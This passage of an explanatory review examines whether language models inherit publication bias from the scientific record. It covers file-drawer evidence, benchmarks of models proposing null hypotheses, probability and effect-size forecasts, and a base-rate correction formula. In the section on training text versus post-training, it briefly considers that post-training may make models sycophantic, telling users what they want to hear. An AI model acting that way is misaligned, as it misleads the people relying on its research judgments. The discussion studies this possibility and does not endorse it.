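# Correcting publication bias in language models through training data and through instruction

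## How selective publication reaches a language model

Publication bias is the tendency for a study's result to affect whether researchers write it up and whether a journal publishes it. A psychologist who finds that a new therapy reduces anxiety usually writes a paper, but one who finds no difference between the therapy and a placebo often moves on to another project and leaves the data in a drawer. Researchers also call this the "file drawer problem", and complaints about it date back to at least 1959. As a result of this bias, the published record makes effects look larger and more common than they are, and scientists spend money repeating work that has already failed elsewhere.

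Large language models learn from text, and the scientific part of that text is mostly published work. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that a model trained on it learns a picture of science in which most experiments succeed, and so misjudges which lines of research are worth pursuing. This is called inherited selection bias, a distortion in a model's outputs that comes from training on a record selected by result. Lee doesn't test the argument with an experiment, and the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. The training text also includes many papers about publication bias, so a model could in principle learn to discount published results.

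The main ways to correct the distortion are to show a model the existing null results more often, construct examples of failure, train the model on records of what worked and what didn't, or give it instructions when using it. Which of these makes sense depends partly on what happened to the missing results.

### From the experiment to the training text

A study has to pass several steps before anyone can read it. For survey experiments, *Knowledge Production Processes* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2023) lists these steps as finding funding, collecting and analysing the data, writing a paper, submitting it, and getting it accepted. The researcher knows the result from the analysis onward, and a study with a null result can drop out at any later step. Normally nobody can count the studies that drop out, because nobody has a list of all the studies that researchers ran.

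One American programme, Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), does have such a list. It pays for survey experiments on representative samples of US adults and accepts proposals only after peer review. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced 221 TESS studies from 2002 to 2012 and emailed the researchers when they could find no paper. They called a result strong if the data supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if few or none were supported, and mixed otherwise.

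| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| Strong | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 |

Most of the loss happens because researchers don't write up their null results. They never wrote up 65% of the null results, compared with 4% of the strong ones. Among the studies that were written up, 10 of 17 with null results and 56 of 87 with strong results were published, and Franco and colleagues found no significant difference at that stage. They also had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had abandoned a null result. Fifteen thought such a result had no chance of publication, even when they found it interesting themselves. Nine had given it lower priority than other work. The remaining two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

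Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, attributes missing negative results both to researchers, who prefer not to submit them, and to editors and reviewers, who are more likely to reject them. The TESS evidence points mainly to researchers not submitting, though authors who give up are often guessing what an editor would do. Moniz and colleagues surveyed people who applied to TESS between 2012 and 2018 and found the same pattern in a milder form. Among funded researchers, 28% had not written up their null results, down from 65% in the earlier period, and journals had accepted about four in five submitted papers whether or not the main result was significant. Journals may still be biased against null results, because authors choose which ones to submit and may well choose the best. The published version of the study, *The file drawer problem in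 social science survey experiments* (2025), likewise describes the problem as persistent but substantially smaller than a decade before.

Published studies do not always report all of their results. Franco and colleagues compared political science questionnaires with the articles that came out of them and found that the average questionnaire had 8.7 outcome measures, while the average article reported 5.5.

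Even when null results are published, the abstract, the short summary at the start of a paper, often omits them. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, estimate that a political science study with one significant result and four nulls has about a one-in-five chance of mentioning any of the nulls in its abstract. Many scholars read only the abstract. A language model's training text is probably weighted toward abstracts too, since they are free online and many full articles are not. News stories and textbooks then repeat the findings that were published and highlighted, and that coverage also enters the training text.

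### Where a remedy can act

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next fragment of text from the ones before it, using a very large body of text that includes papers and abstracts. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into a useful assistant, for instance by training it on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It can be part of post-training, or an outside team can do it later for its own purposes. Once the model is in use, a system prompt can supply standing instructions ahead of the user's request without changing the weights.

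Upsampling, which means showing a model some documents more often than they occur in the corpus, fits most naturally in pretraining, though it can also be used in fine-tuning. Synthetic counterexamples are training items constructed so that an expected effect or success is absent, and they can go into either stage. Records of real successes and failures usually enter through fine-tuning. Instructions come after training. They take little effort and are easy to withdraw, but they can draw only on what the model has already learned and any evidence the user supplies.

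### Kinds of result that go missing

A null result is a finding of no detectable effect, difference or relationship. For example, one TESS researcher tested whether people believe a factual claim more readily when it is labelled as testimony, and found that the label typically made little difference. "Negative result" is a broader term that covers null results, failed replications, and experiments that did not produce the intended outcome, such as a chemical reaction that yields none of the desired product.

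A failed replication is a repeat of an earlier study that does not reproduce its finding. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate positive findings from 164 papers. About 49% of the papers held up, meaning that the repeat gave a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original. By the usual convention, a result is significant if data at least that extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time were there no effect. Another 40% showed a null effect, and in roughly a tenth the repeat was significant in a pattern opposed to the original. So a failed replication is usually, but not always, a null result. It does not prove the first study wrong, because the repeat may be flawed or may differ from the original in some way that nobody thought important.

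An inconclusive result leaves open whether the effect is absent or the study missed it. How informative such a result is depends largely on statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. Briggs and colleagues take 25% as the average power of tests in political science. At that level, a test misses a real effect three times in four, so a null result is weak evidence that the effect is absent. A large study with a narrow margin of error around zero can rule out any effect big enough to care about, but only 0.42% of the statistical abstracts in their sample contain a claim to have done so.

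Lee proposes sorting failures into flawed methods, sound experiments that found nothing, and cases where nobody can tell which. A training set that lumps them together could teach a model that effects are absent when the studies were only too small to detect them.

### How strong the filter is

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect their data, and commits to publishing the paper whatever they find. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

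A little algebra turns those two percentages into a measure of the filter. Let q be the share of all studies that come out null, and let s be the rate at which nulls reach print relative to positive results, so that s = 1 means no bias and s = 0.5 means a null has half the chance of a positive. Then

published null share = qs / (qs + 1 − q)

Writing p for the published null share and solving for s gives

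s = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

Suppose the Registered Reports show what psychologists find when the result cannot affect publication. Then q = 0.56. The standard papers give p = 0.04, so s = (0.04 × 0.44) / (0.56 × 0.96), or about 0.033. A null result is therefore about one-thirtieth as likely to be published as a positive one. Out of 1,000 studies, 440 would be positive and 560 null, and if every positive result were published, only about 18 of the null results would be.

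Briggs and colleagues found a similar pattern in political science using a different method. They used a language model to code 101,475 articles from 156 journals, of which 39,820 used statistics. Of the statistical articles' abstracts, 94% contain at least one non-null result, 18% at least one null result, and 1.7% only null results. The null-only share barely changed between 2010 and 2024. It was higher in preregistered work, where authors file their plans in advance, but still only 6.3%.

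To estimate how many nulls to expect, they assumed that three quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true, which they consider generous. With 25% power and the usual 5% false-positive rate, 80% of individual tests should come out null. A study with five independent tests then has a 0.8⁵ chance, about 33%, of finding no significant results. For such studies to make up so little of the published record, each can have only about a 3.8% chance, or one in twenty-six, of appearing with any of its nulls in the abstract. The model sets the chance of appearing at 100% for a study with a significant result. Across the assumptions they consider plausible, significant results are ten to a hundred times more likely to enter the record than nulls, and the psychology figure of thirty falls inside that range.

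The agreement is encouraging, but the psychology figure depends on the doubtful assumption that Registered Reports and standard papers test the same sort of hypothesis. In an earlier and slightly smaller version of the comparison, Scheel (2019), in *Positive result rates in psychology*, found that nearly two thirds of the Registered Reports contained replications, while none of the standard papers did. People often replicate a finding because they doubt it. Among the Registered Reports, the positive rate was 36% for replications and 54% for original studies, though the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Replacing 44% with 54% in the formula raises s from one in thirty to about one in twenty. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports when they expect a null result and want a guarantee of publication, and the formula cannot correct for that.

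The filter is much weaker in TESS, where the full list of studies exists. There q is 48/221 and p is 10/106, so s is about 0.38. Measured against strong results alone, it is about one third, far above one thirtieth. Part of the gap probably reflects the kind of studies TESS includes. TESS requires adequate power, and researchers who have won a competitive grant have more reason to publish whatever they find. For these reasons, Franco and colleagues think their figures are, if anything, low for social science.

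The rest may come from null results that authors turned into positive ones. The formula treats each study's result as fixed, yet an author can try other analyses until one is significant, or rewrite the hypothesis to fit the data. If, for illustration, authors turned half of the 560 nulls among the 1,000 psychology studies into positives, journals would have to print about 30 of the remaining 280, or one in nine, to produce a published null share of 4%. Briggs and colleagues treat their estimate as the joint effect of nonpublication and conversion, and do not try to separate them. The two processes harm a language model differently. An unpublished null leaves a gap in the training text that more null results might fill, whereas a converted null adds a false success for the model to learn from.

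Some fields have little publication bias. In *Characterizing the File Drawer*, Bergman and Chowanajin (2026) gathered 82 randomised trials of programmes that send parents texts, calls or app messages about their children's schooling, and used trial registries and funders' records to find the ones nobody had written up. For test scores, the outcome on which they had the best data, researchers wrote up statistically insignificant results at high rates. A model trained on the whole literature has learned from fields with little publication bias and fields with much more, and a single discount on every published success that was right for political science would be much too harsh for these trials.

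## Whether models show the bias, and where it comes from

The argument that models inherit selection bias has three premises: the scientific record contains too many positive results, models trained on that record absorb the skew, and the skew then appears in their output. The first premise holds for many fields, but the other two could be false. Post-training, for example, could remove some of the skew or add more.

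The skew could appear in several ways. A model asked for hypotheses might rarely suggest that an effect is absent. It might overestimate how likely experiments are to succeed or how large effects are. It might also favour positive claims over negative ones when it judges or summarises research. A model can show one of these biases without the others. A scientist who proposes only positive hypotheses, because those are the interesting ones, may know that most of them will fail. So getting a model to propose more null hypotheses won't necessarily improve its forecasts.

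### Proposing null hypotheses

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of what models propose. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), mostly from biology and medicine. They used a language model to extract from each paper its question, some factual background, and the authors' hypotheses. They then gave only the question and background to 26 language models from eight companies, and asked each model for as many hypotheses as the authors had stated. They left out arXiv, the best-known preprint site, because its papers are a standard part of training text and a model might have recited the authors' hypotheses from memory.

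A hypothesis counted as null only if it predicted no effect, no difference or no relationship. The formal null that accompanies every hypothesis in a statistical test, which the researcher hopes to reject, did not count. One paper with a hypothesis that did count was about political hostility in the United States. It predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not change how much they disliked the other party, because that dislike rests on stable identities. Given the same question, GPT-4o predicted that more content from the other side would reduce hostility. OpenAI's o3 predicted that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

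Bao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify null hypotheses, using 1,000 nulls and 1,000 other hypotheses, all written by a language model. It correctly labeled 99.5% of the examples held back from training. By its count, human authors proposed a null in 0.8% of papers. Every model did so less often, and nearly all of them did so in fewer than 0.4%. In a random sample of 10,000 papers, the human rate was 1.03%, and the highest rate among 18 models was 0.33%, from Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's rate was 0.02%, and o1 proposed a null for only one paper.

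The classifier can't often mislabel ordinary hypotheses as nulls, because it flagged only one of o1's 10,000 answers. Otherwise, with rates this low, an error rate of 0.5% could produce more mistakes than there are real nulls. The classifier is more likely to miss nulls, since it relies on stock phrases such as "no effect". Missed nulls would create a false gap only if models phrase their nulls more unusually than scientists do. The classifier was trained on a model's own writing, so it should, if anything, be better at recognising the models' phrasing.

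Models were somewhat more likely to propose a null when the authors had proposed one, but in 90.6% of those cases none of the 26 models did. The best model, Ministral 3B, proposed one in 1.85% of these cases. The gap remained when Bao and colleagues supplied more of the paper's introduction, and a model with live web search did no better.

These models almost certainly propose few nulls, but it is less clear that this is a mistake. The prompt asked for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible", and a model that understood journals perfectly would avoid nulls because of the word "publishable". Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the human authors also had information the models lacked, including preliminary results. Some authors may even have found a null first and then written it up as their prediction.

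The rate at which scientists propose a null is also a poor guide to how often effects are absent. They did so in fewer than one paper in a hundred, yet in psychology's Registered Reports the data failed to support the first hypothesis 56% of the time. If a model also nearly always proposes an effect, its list of hypotheses doesn't show what probability it would give each one if asked. The 26 models also date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may differ for the stronger models now in use.

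### Estimating the chance of success

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models for probabilities directly. They wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, projects, business, policy and health. For each one, a model estimated the probability of a good outcome and, separately, the probability of the matching bad outcome. They call these inverted pairs, and score each pair with a measure they call Skew:

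Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Suppose a model gives a student a 70% chance of passing an exam and, when asked the opposite question, a 40% chance of not passing. The second answer implies a 60% chance of passing, so the Skew is 70 − 60 = +10. A model whose two answers add up to 100% scores zero. Cho and Koshiyama read a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

Of the 16 models tested, 14 had positive average scores. The highest was GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, at +16.6. Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-5.4-mini both scored +13.1, GPT-5.4 scored +10.0, and Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 had the lowest positive score at +4.2. The two negative scores came from Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7, while the company's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it and the bias disappeared.

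This looks like good evidence of optimism until you rearrange the formula:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Success and failure now play the same role in the Skew score. A model that gives 70% to success and 40% to failure scores +10, but so does a model that gives 40% to success and 70% to failure, which is not optimistic. Skew measures a tendency to give too much probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. A model that gave a doomed company a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would be far too optimistic, yet it would score zero. The example at the start of the paper, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a Skew of −15, which counts as pessimistic.

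Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise this when they look at the two estimates separately. GPT-5.4-mini's estimates averaged about 7 points above 50 for success and 6 for failure, which they describe as inflation of both rather than optimism in one direction. Sonnet's negative score came almost entirely from low estimates of success. But the scenarios are invented and have no true answers, so nobody can say which estimates are too high or too low. The scenarios also don't include scientific hypotheses. OptimismBench shows that models are inconsistent about probability, but not whether they overrate the chance that an experiment will work.

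In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used published data to build about 96,000 biological hypotheses with known answers. A typical one states that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. They showed models the results of related experiments and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. The two frontier models they tested, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were too pessimistic, giving probabilities that were too low on average.

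Both models had some discrimination, the ability to rank real effects above absent ones. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Opus 5 would give the supported one a higher probability about 75% of the time. But both models were poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities did not closely match how often their predictions turned out to be true. As a result, neither model's overall accuracy was significantly better than answering 50% every time.

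If models generally overestimated how often effects are present, this benchmark should have shown it. But their low probabilities don't establish a general bias in the other direction. The base rate, the share of hypotheses in which the effect is present, was 50% only because Igoe and colleagues balanced the set that way, and the original datasets were lopsided. If most drugs don't affect most genes, as seems plausible, a low probability could be about right for the original experiments but too low for the benchmark.

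### Estimating the size of an effect

The best evidence on effect sizes comes from forecasts of real trials. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models read researchers' registered plans for studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and predict the results. Vivalt used only studies whose findings first became public in 2026, after each model's training data ended, and gave the models no web access. In one question, the models had to predict how much a pricing scheme would raise the probability that a shop visitor bought something. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers and includes secondary outcomes and effects on subgroups.

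Vivalt expressed the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies from person to person, to combine results measured on different scales. The table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts, which penalises large misses heavily. Newer models have fewer eligible papers because their training data ends later.

| Forecaster | Papers from January 2026 on (1,459 questions) | Papers from May 2026 on (862 questions) |
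|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 0.021 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | 0.074 | 0.035 |

All the models beat the average of the other papers, and they beat a forecast of zero every time. Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect, which is less than one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points.

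A model could make small errors and still tend to overestimate effects. To check for this, Vivalt fitted straight lines relating forecasts to results. On the papers from May onward, the slopes were 0.86 for Opus 4.8, 0.90 for Fable 5 and 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra. The lines probably predict results from forecasts, since Vivalt's main calibration chart groups the questions by forecast and shows the average result in each group. In that case, the ideal slope is 1, and a slope of 0.86 means that when one forecast is 0.20 SD higher than another, the result is on average only about 0.17 SD higher. If the lines also pass through zero, the models overstate effects by 11% to 16%. If the lines instead predict forecasts from results, a slope below 1 is not evidence of exaggeration, because random error in the results would flatten the line even for an excellent forecaster.

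So current models exaggerate effects slightly at most when their forecasts are compared with results that researchers have made public. This comparison leaves out trials that researchers dropped after a null result, because the registry has their plans but no results. Suppose 60 of 100 registered trials report an average effect of 0.10 SD, and the 40 that nobody wrote up would have averaged 0.02 SD. A model that forecasts 0.10 SD for every trial matches the average of the 60. But the average for all 100 is 0.068 SD, so the model overstates effects by nearly half. The test misses this error because the same selection shaped both the model's training text and the test.

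The problem may well be smaller in practice, because most of the 36 papers are working papers that journals have not yet accepted or rejected. But a sample of working papers still leaves out the null results that researchers never wrote up, which were most of the missing null results in TESS. Some outcomes may be missing from the papers too. The registered plans produced 14,103 questions, of which only 5,307 matched a reported result. Many of the others probably failed to match for ordinary reasons, such as a change in how the researchers measured something, but researchers also leave out outcomes that showed no effect.

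Unpublished studies with known results would make a better test. Vivalt cites a related *Nature* paper, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which mainly covers survey experiments in psychology and political science. TESS could supply similar forecasting questions, including ones about unpublished null results.

Unlike Vivalt, Ashokkumar and colleagues derive their predictions from simulation. A model answers as each participant in turn, and the researcher compares the simulated groups as if they were groups of people. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, summarise work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to simulate dozens of psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of the published main effects, but its effects were often larger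 than the human ones, and it often gave significant results where the original studies had found none.

A model that had absorbed publication bias would produce results close to these. A simpler explanation is that simulated participants tend to differ from one another less than real people do, as Li and Ji (2026) note in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. A significance test compares the gap between two groups with the variation inside them. Suppose two groups of 200 differ by 0.1 points on average. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap equals one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, and is far from significant. If the standard deviation is only 0.4 points, the same gap is 2.5 standard errors and counts as significant. The effect measured in standard deviations also grows, from 0.10 to 0.25. Too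 little variation can therefore produce both problems that Cui and colleagues found, even if the model gets the raw difference right. Some of the original studies may also have reported null results because they were too small to detect a real effect.

Inflation also varies a lot between models. Hoq and Weninger used language models to simulate an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of news headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. The label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings. In the simulated ratings, it explained about 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 0.1% for Gemma 2 9B, but nearly 17% for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the three. Anyone who attributes the inflation to the scientific literature would need to explain why only the smallest model showed it, since all three presumably trained on a good deal of published research.

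Li and Ji used three small, older models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes. The simulated effects differed from the real ones by about 9 percentage points, roughly twice the error of ordinary regression models fitted to human responses. But the errors went in both directions. GPT-4o-mini overestimated how much some messages changed people's beliefs and underestimated how much one exercise changed what they did.

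### Judging research

Bao and colleagues also tested models as judges. Thousands of scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, scoring novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true from 1 to 9. Three models then rated the same hypotheses. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the models rated almost everything slightly above the middle of the scale. The correlation between model and human ratings never exceeded 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement.

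Two of the models also compared the authors' hypotheses with AI-generated ones for the same papers. Both rated the AI-generated hypotheses as more novel, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and by 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They rated the two sets about equally likely to be true.

Bao and colleagues treat this reluctance to reject ideas as a second form of the failure to propose nulls. The two may be related, but a lenient judge isn't necessarily biased towards positive findings. Almost every hypothesis in the judging experiment predicted an effect, so the experiment can't show whether a model would rate a null result lower. One could test that by giving a model two versions of a study that differ only in the result and comparing its ratings. The experiment also didn't include summaries, where a model that learned from abstracts might well leave out most null results, as authors do. One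 could test that by having a model summarize papers with one significant result and four nulls, and counting how many of the nulls it mentions.

### Training text or post-training

Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely propose nulls because nulls are rare in training text, and that compressing a huge body of text into a model may make rare patterns rarer still. The main rival explanation is that post-training can make a model sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Someone who asks for research ideas probably prefers a bold prediction to a prediction of no effect.

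Comparing a base model, which has only been pretrained, with its post-trained version can help separate these explanations. The base model should already avoid nulls if the training text is responsible, but should propose many more than the post-trained version if post-training is responsible. Bao and colleagues compared three pairs and found that post-training cut the rate of nulls by 71.1% in Qwen3-4B and by 91.0% in Ministral-3B, but raised it by 3% in OLMo-3-7B. They correctly conclude that base models do not consistently propose more nulls, but the large drops in two of the three pairs are hard to explain by training text alone. Three small models are too few to show which pattern is typical.

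Cho and Koshiyama ran the same kind of comparison on eleven pairs, using their Skew score:

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
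| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

Post-training lowered the scores of all five Qwen models and raised the scores of all four Llama models. Gemma's score rose by more than 50 points, and Mistral's fell slightly. Cho and Koshiyama suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the difference between Qwen and Llama arises because Qwen's training puts more weight on truthfulness and Llama's puts more on helpfulness.

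The base models don't lean in a common direction either, since six scored above zero and five below. One would expect a more consistent direction if training on the same kinds of success stories had biased them all the same way. This is only weak evidence against the inheritance argument, because Skew doesn't really measure optimism. Base models are also hard to question, since they continue a text instead of following instructions. The base version of Mistral-Small gave a usable answer only about 11% of the time, and the base versions of the two Llama-3.1 models did so about 60% of the time. Comparing base and post-trained models does show that post-training can change a model's stated probabilities a lot, and in opposite directions depending on who does it.

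Even if base models reliably avoided nulls, publication bias might not be the reason. The bias mainly affects which results get published, while Bao and colleagues measured hypotheses, and scientists rarely predict a null. If journals published every study, scientists would still predict an effect in most papers, and a model trained on those papers could learn to do the same. The papers would just report many more failed predictions. A fuller record might therefore improve a model's forecasts of results while hardly changing the hypotheses it proposes.

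Use of language models may also be skewing the published literature further toward positive results. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 for statements of no effect or no difference, and found none in about three quarters of them. That share had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, especially in medicine. If AI caused the rise, later models will be trained on a more skewed literature. The timing doesn't prove that it did, and Briggs and colleagues, using a different measure, saw little change in political science up to 2024. When Bao and colleagues had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts, the rate of null statements stayed the same, so any effect of AI probably comes from the questions researchers choose to ask rather than from help with writing.

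The only well-established sign of the bias is that models rarely propose nulls, and this has been shown mainly in models that are now a generation or more old. Some simulations exaggerate effects, but recent models' direct forecasts exaggerate them only slightly, at least for studies with public results. The evidence does not show that models generally overrate the chance of success, or that they prefer positive findings when they judge research.

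The cause is still uncertain because none of these studies changed the training text and measured the effect on the model. If post-training removes most of the null results a base model would propose, as it did in Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B, adding null results to the pretraining text may achieve little unless developers also change post-training.

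## What a corrected model should predict

Anyone who wants to correct a model for inherited selection bias has to choose a reference population, the set of studies or hypotheses over which its forecasts should be correct. Forecasts can be right on average for one population and badly wrong for another, so it makes no sense to call a model "unbiased" without naming the population.

### Published studies, all studies and all hypotheses

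Suppose you ask a model how likely it is that a psychology experiment supported its main hypothesis, without giving it any other details. If you mean experiments in ordinary published papers, the right answer is about 96%, based on the sample that Scheel and colleagues compared with Registered Reports. If you mean all the experiments psychologists run, it is about 44%, provided Registered Reports are representative of them.

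The share of hypotheses that experiments would support is probably lower still among all those a researcher might pose, since researchers try to test ideas that have a good chance of working. Nobody knows how much lower it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program lists 1,000 untested hypotheses and 100 of them are true. Experiments with 80% power would support 80 of the true ones and, at the usual 5% false-positive rate, 45 of the 900 false ones. A corrected model should then give a hypothesis picked at random from the list a 12.5% chance of being supported.

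The right rate depends on what the model is used for. A person guessing what a journal article will report should use the published rate. A funder reading a grant proposal needs to know how often similar studies succeed, including the ones that never become papers. An automated research system needs the success rate of its own hypotheses, which it can learn only by testing many of them. A model corrected to 44% would suit the funder, but its predictions would be far too low for journal articles and probably too high for the automated system's hypotheses.

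A corrected model should also give very different forecasts for "Will this paper report a significant effect?" and "Will this particular estimate be significant?" Žanko and Culina, in *The significance gap*, analysed 26,547 results from 359 papers in five leading ecology journals. Just under half of the results were significant, but 98.9% of the papers had at least one significant result. This is not surprising, because the typical paper reported about 30 estimates. If the estimates were independent, 99.0% of papers should contain a significant one.

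### Absent, small and undetected effects

A study can give a null result because there is no effect, because the effect is very small, or because the study had too few participants to detect a sizeable one. The table shows how often a trial with two equal groups would give a significant result in each case. Effects are in standard deviations (SD).

| True effect | 100 participants | 10,000 participants |
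|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 SD | 6% | 71% |
| 0.30 SD | 32% | Nearly 100% |

An effect of 0.05 SD is realistic. Bergman and Chowanajin estimate that messages to parents raise children's test scores by this much, after correcting for the trials nobody wrote up.

In the small trial, a null result is the most likely outcome in all three cases. A model that learns only "null result" from that trial can't tell the cases apart. It would do better to predict the size of the effect separately from the chance that a particular study will detect it.

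When there is no effect, a well-informed model should estimate a size close to zero, with a narrow range, and give any study about a 5% chance of a significant result. For the small effect, it should estimate a size of about 0.05 SD, treat the effect as probably real, and predict that a trial of 100 people will almost certainly fail to detect it. After an underpowered test, it should give a wide range and barely change its probability of an effect. If it initially gave equal probability to an effect of 0.30 SD and to no effect, a null result from the small trial should lower its probability of an effect only from 50% to 42%, while a null result from the large trial should lower it almost to zero.

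### Calibration and discrimination

Lowering a model's forecasts can greatly improve its calibration (how well its probabilities match actual frequencies) without improving its discrimination (how well it ranks real effects above absent ones).

In this example, two models forecast whether each of 200 hypotheses is true, and 80 of them are. Model A gives every hypothesis an 88% chance. Model B gives 96% to each hypothesis in a group of 100, of which 60 are true, and 80% to each of the other 100, of which 20 are true. Both models' forecasts average 88%, but only 40% of the hypotheses are true. The table shows the effect of lowering each model's forecasts until they average 40%.

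| Forecasts | Group with 60 true | Group with 20 true | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original | 88% | 88% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Model A, lowered | 40% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Model B, original | 96% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Model B, lowered | 60% | 20% | 0.71 | 0.20 |

AUC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination.

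Both models are perfectly calibrated after their predictions are lowered. But a lab with a budget for 100 experiments would test 60 true hypotheses if it followed Model B and about 40 if it followed Model A, the same as before the correction.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested how well four language models could predict whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. All four had a higher AUC than a conventional statistical model trained for the task. But under a definition that counted 94.1% of the trials as completed, none had a better Brier score than a forecast that gave every trial the same probability. After the researchers rescaled the models' forecasts with a simple fitted curve, all four beat it. The original forecasts already contained useful information about which trials would be completed, but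 their probabilities were at the wrong level.

### The base-rate correction

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of using a trained diagnostic model during an outbreak. The disease causes the same symptoms as before but is now more common, so the model should assign it a higher probability. Publication bias creates the reverse problem, because successes are more common in the training text than among the studies researchers run, so the predicted probability of success should go down.

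The correction is easiest to work out in odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A probability of 90% is odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9. By Bayes' theorem, the odds for a particular hypothesis are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the details of the case fit a success than a failure. If a model learned its base rate from the corpus, then

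model odds = corpus odds × likelihood ratio

A corrected forecast keeps the likelihood ratio and uses the base rate of the target population:

corrected odds = target odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing one equation by the other removes the likelihood ratio:

corrected odds = model odds × target odds / corpus odds

The formula is well known in statistics, and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) traces it to work by Saerens and colleagues and by Elkan.

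Suppose a model gives a psychology hypothesis a 90% chance of success, the corpus is 96% positive, and the target population is 44% positive. The model odds are 9, the corpus odds are 0.96/0.04 = 24, and the target odds are 0.44/0.56, or about 0.786. The corrected odds are 9 × 0.786/24, or about 0.295, which is a probability of 0.295/1.295, or about 23%.

The answer is far below 44% because a 90% forecast is below average where 96% of published studies succeed. Something in the details must have counted against the hypothesis, so the corrected forecast should also be below average for its population. The same correction would change a forecast of 96% to 44%, 99% to 76%, and 50% to only 3%.

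The multiplier in this example, 0.786/24, is about one thirtieth because psychology's null results are about one thirtieth as likely to be published as positive ones. This difference inflates the odds of success in the published record about thirtyfold, and the correction reverses that by dividing the odds by about thirty. Since the correction multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same number, it doesn't change their order, so discrimination stays the same.

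The correction can also magnify a model's mistakes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log odds stays the same size when the base rate changes, while the error in the probability may grow or shrink. If a model gives 90% when it should have given 95%, its corrected forecast is 23% instead of 38%. Rounding answers to the nearest five points could therefore be enough to make a corrected forecast badly wrong.

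### What the correction assumes

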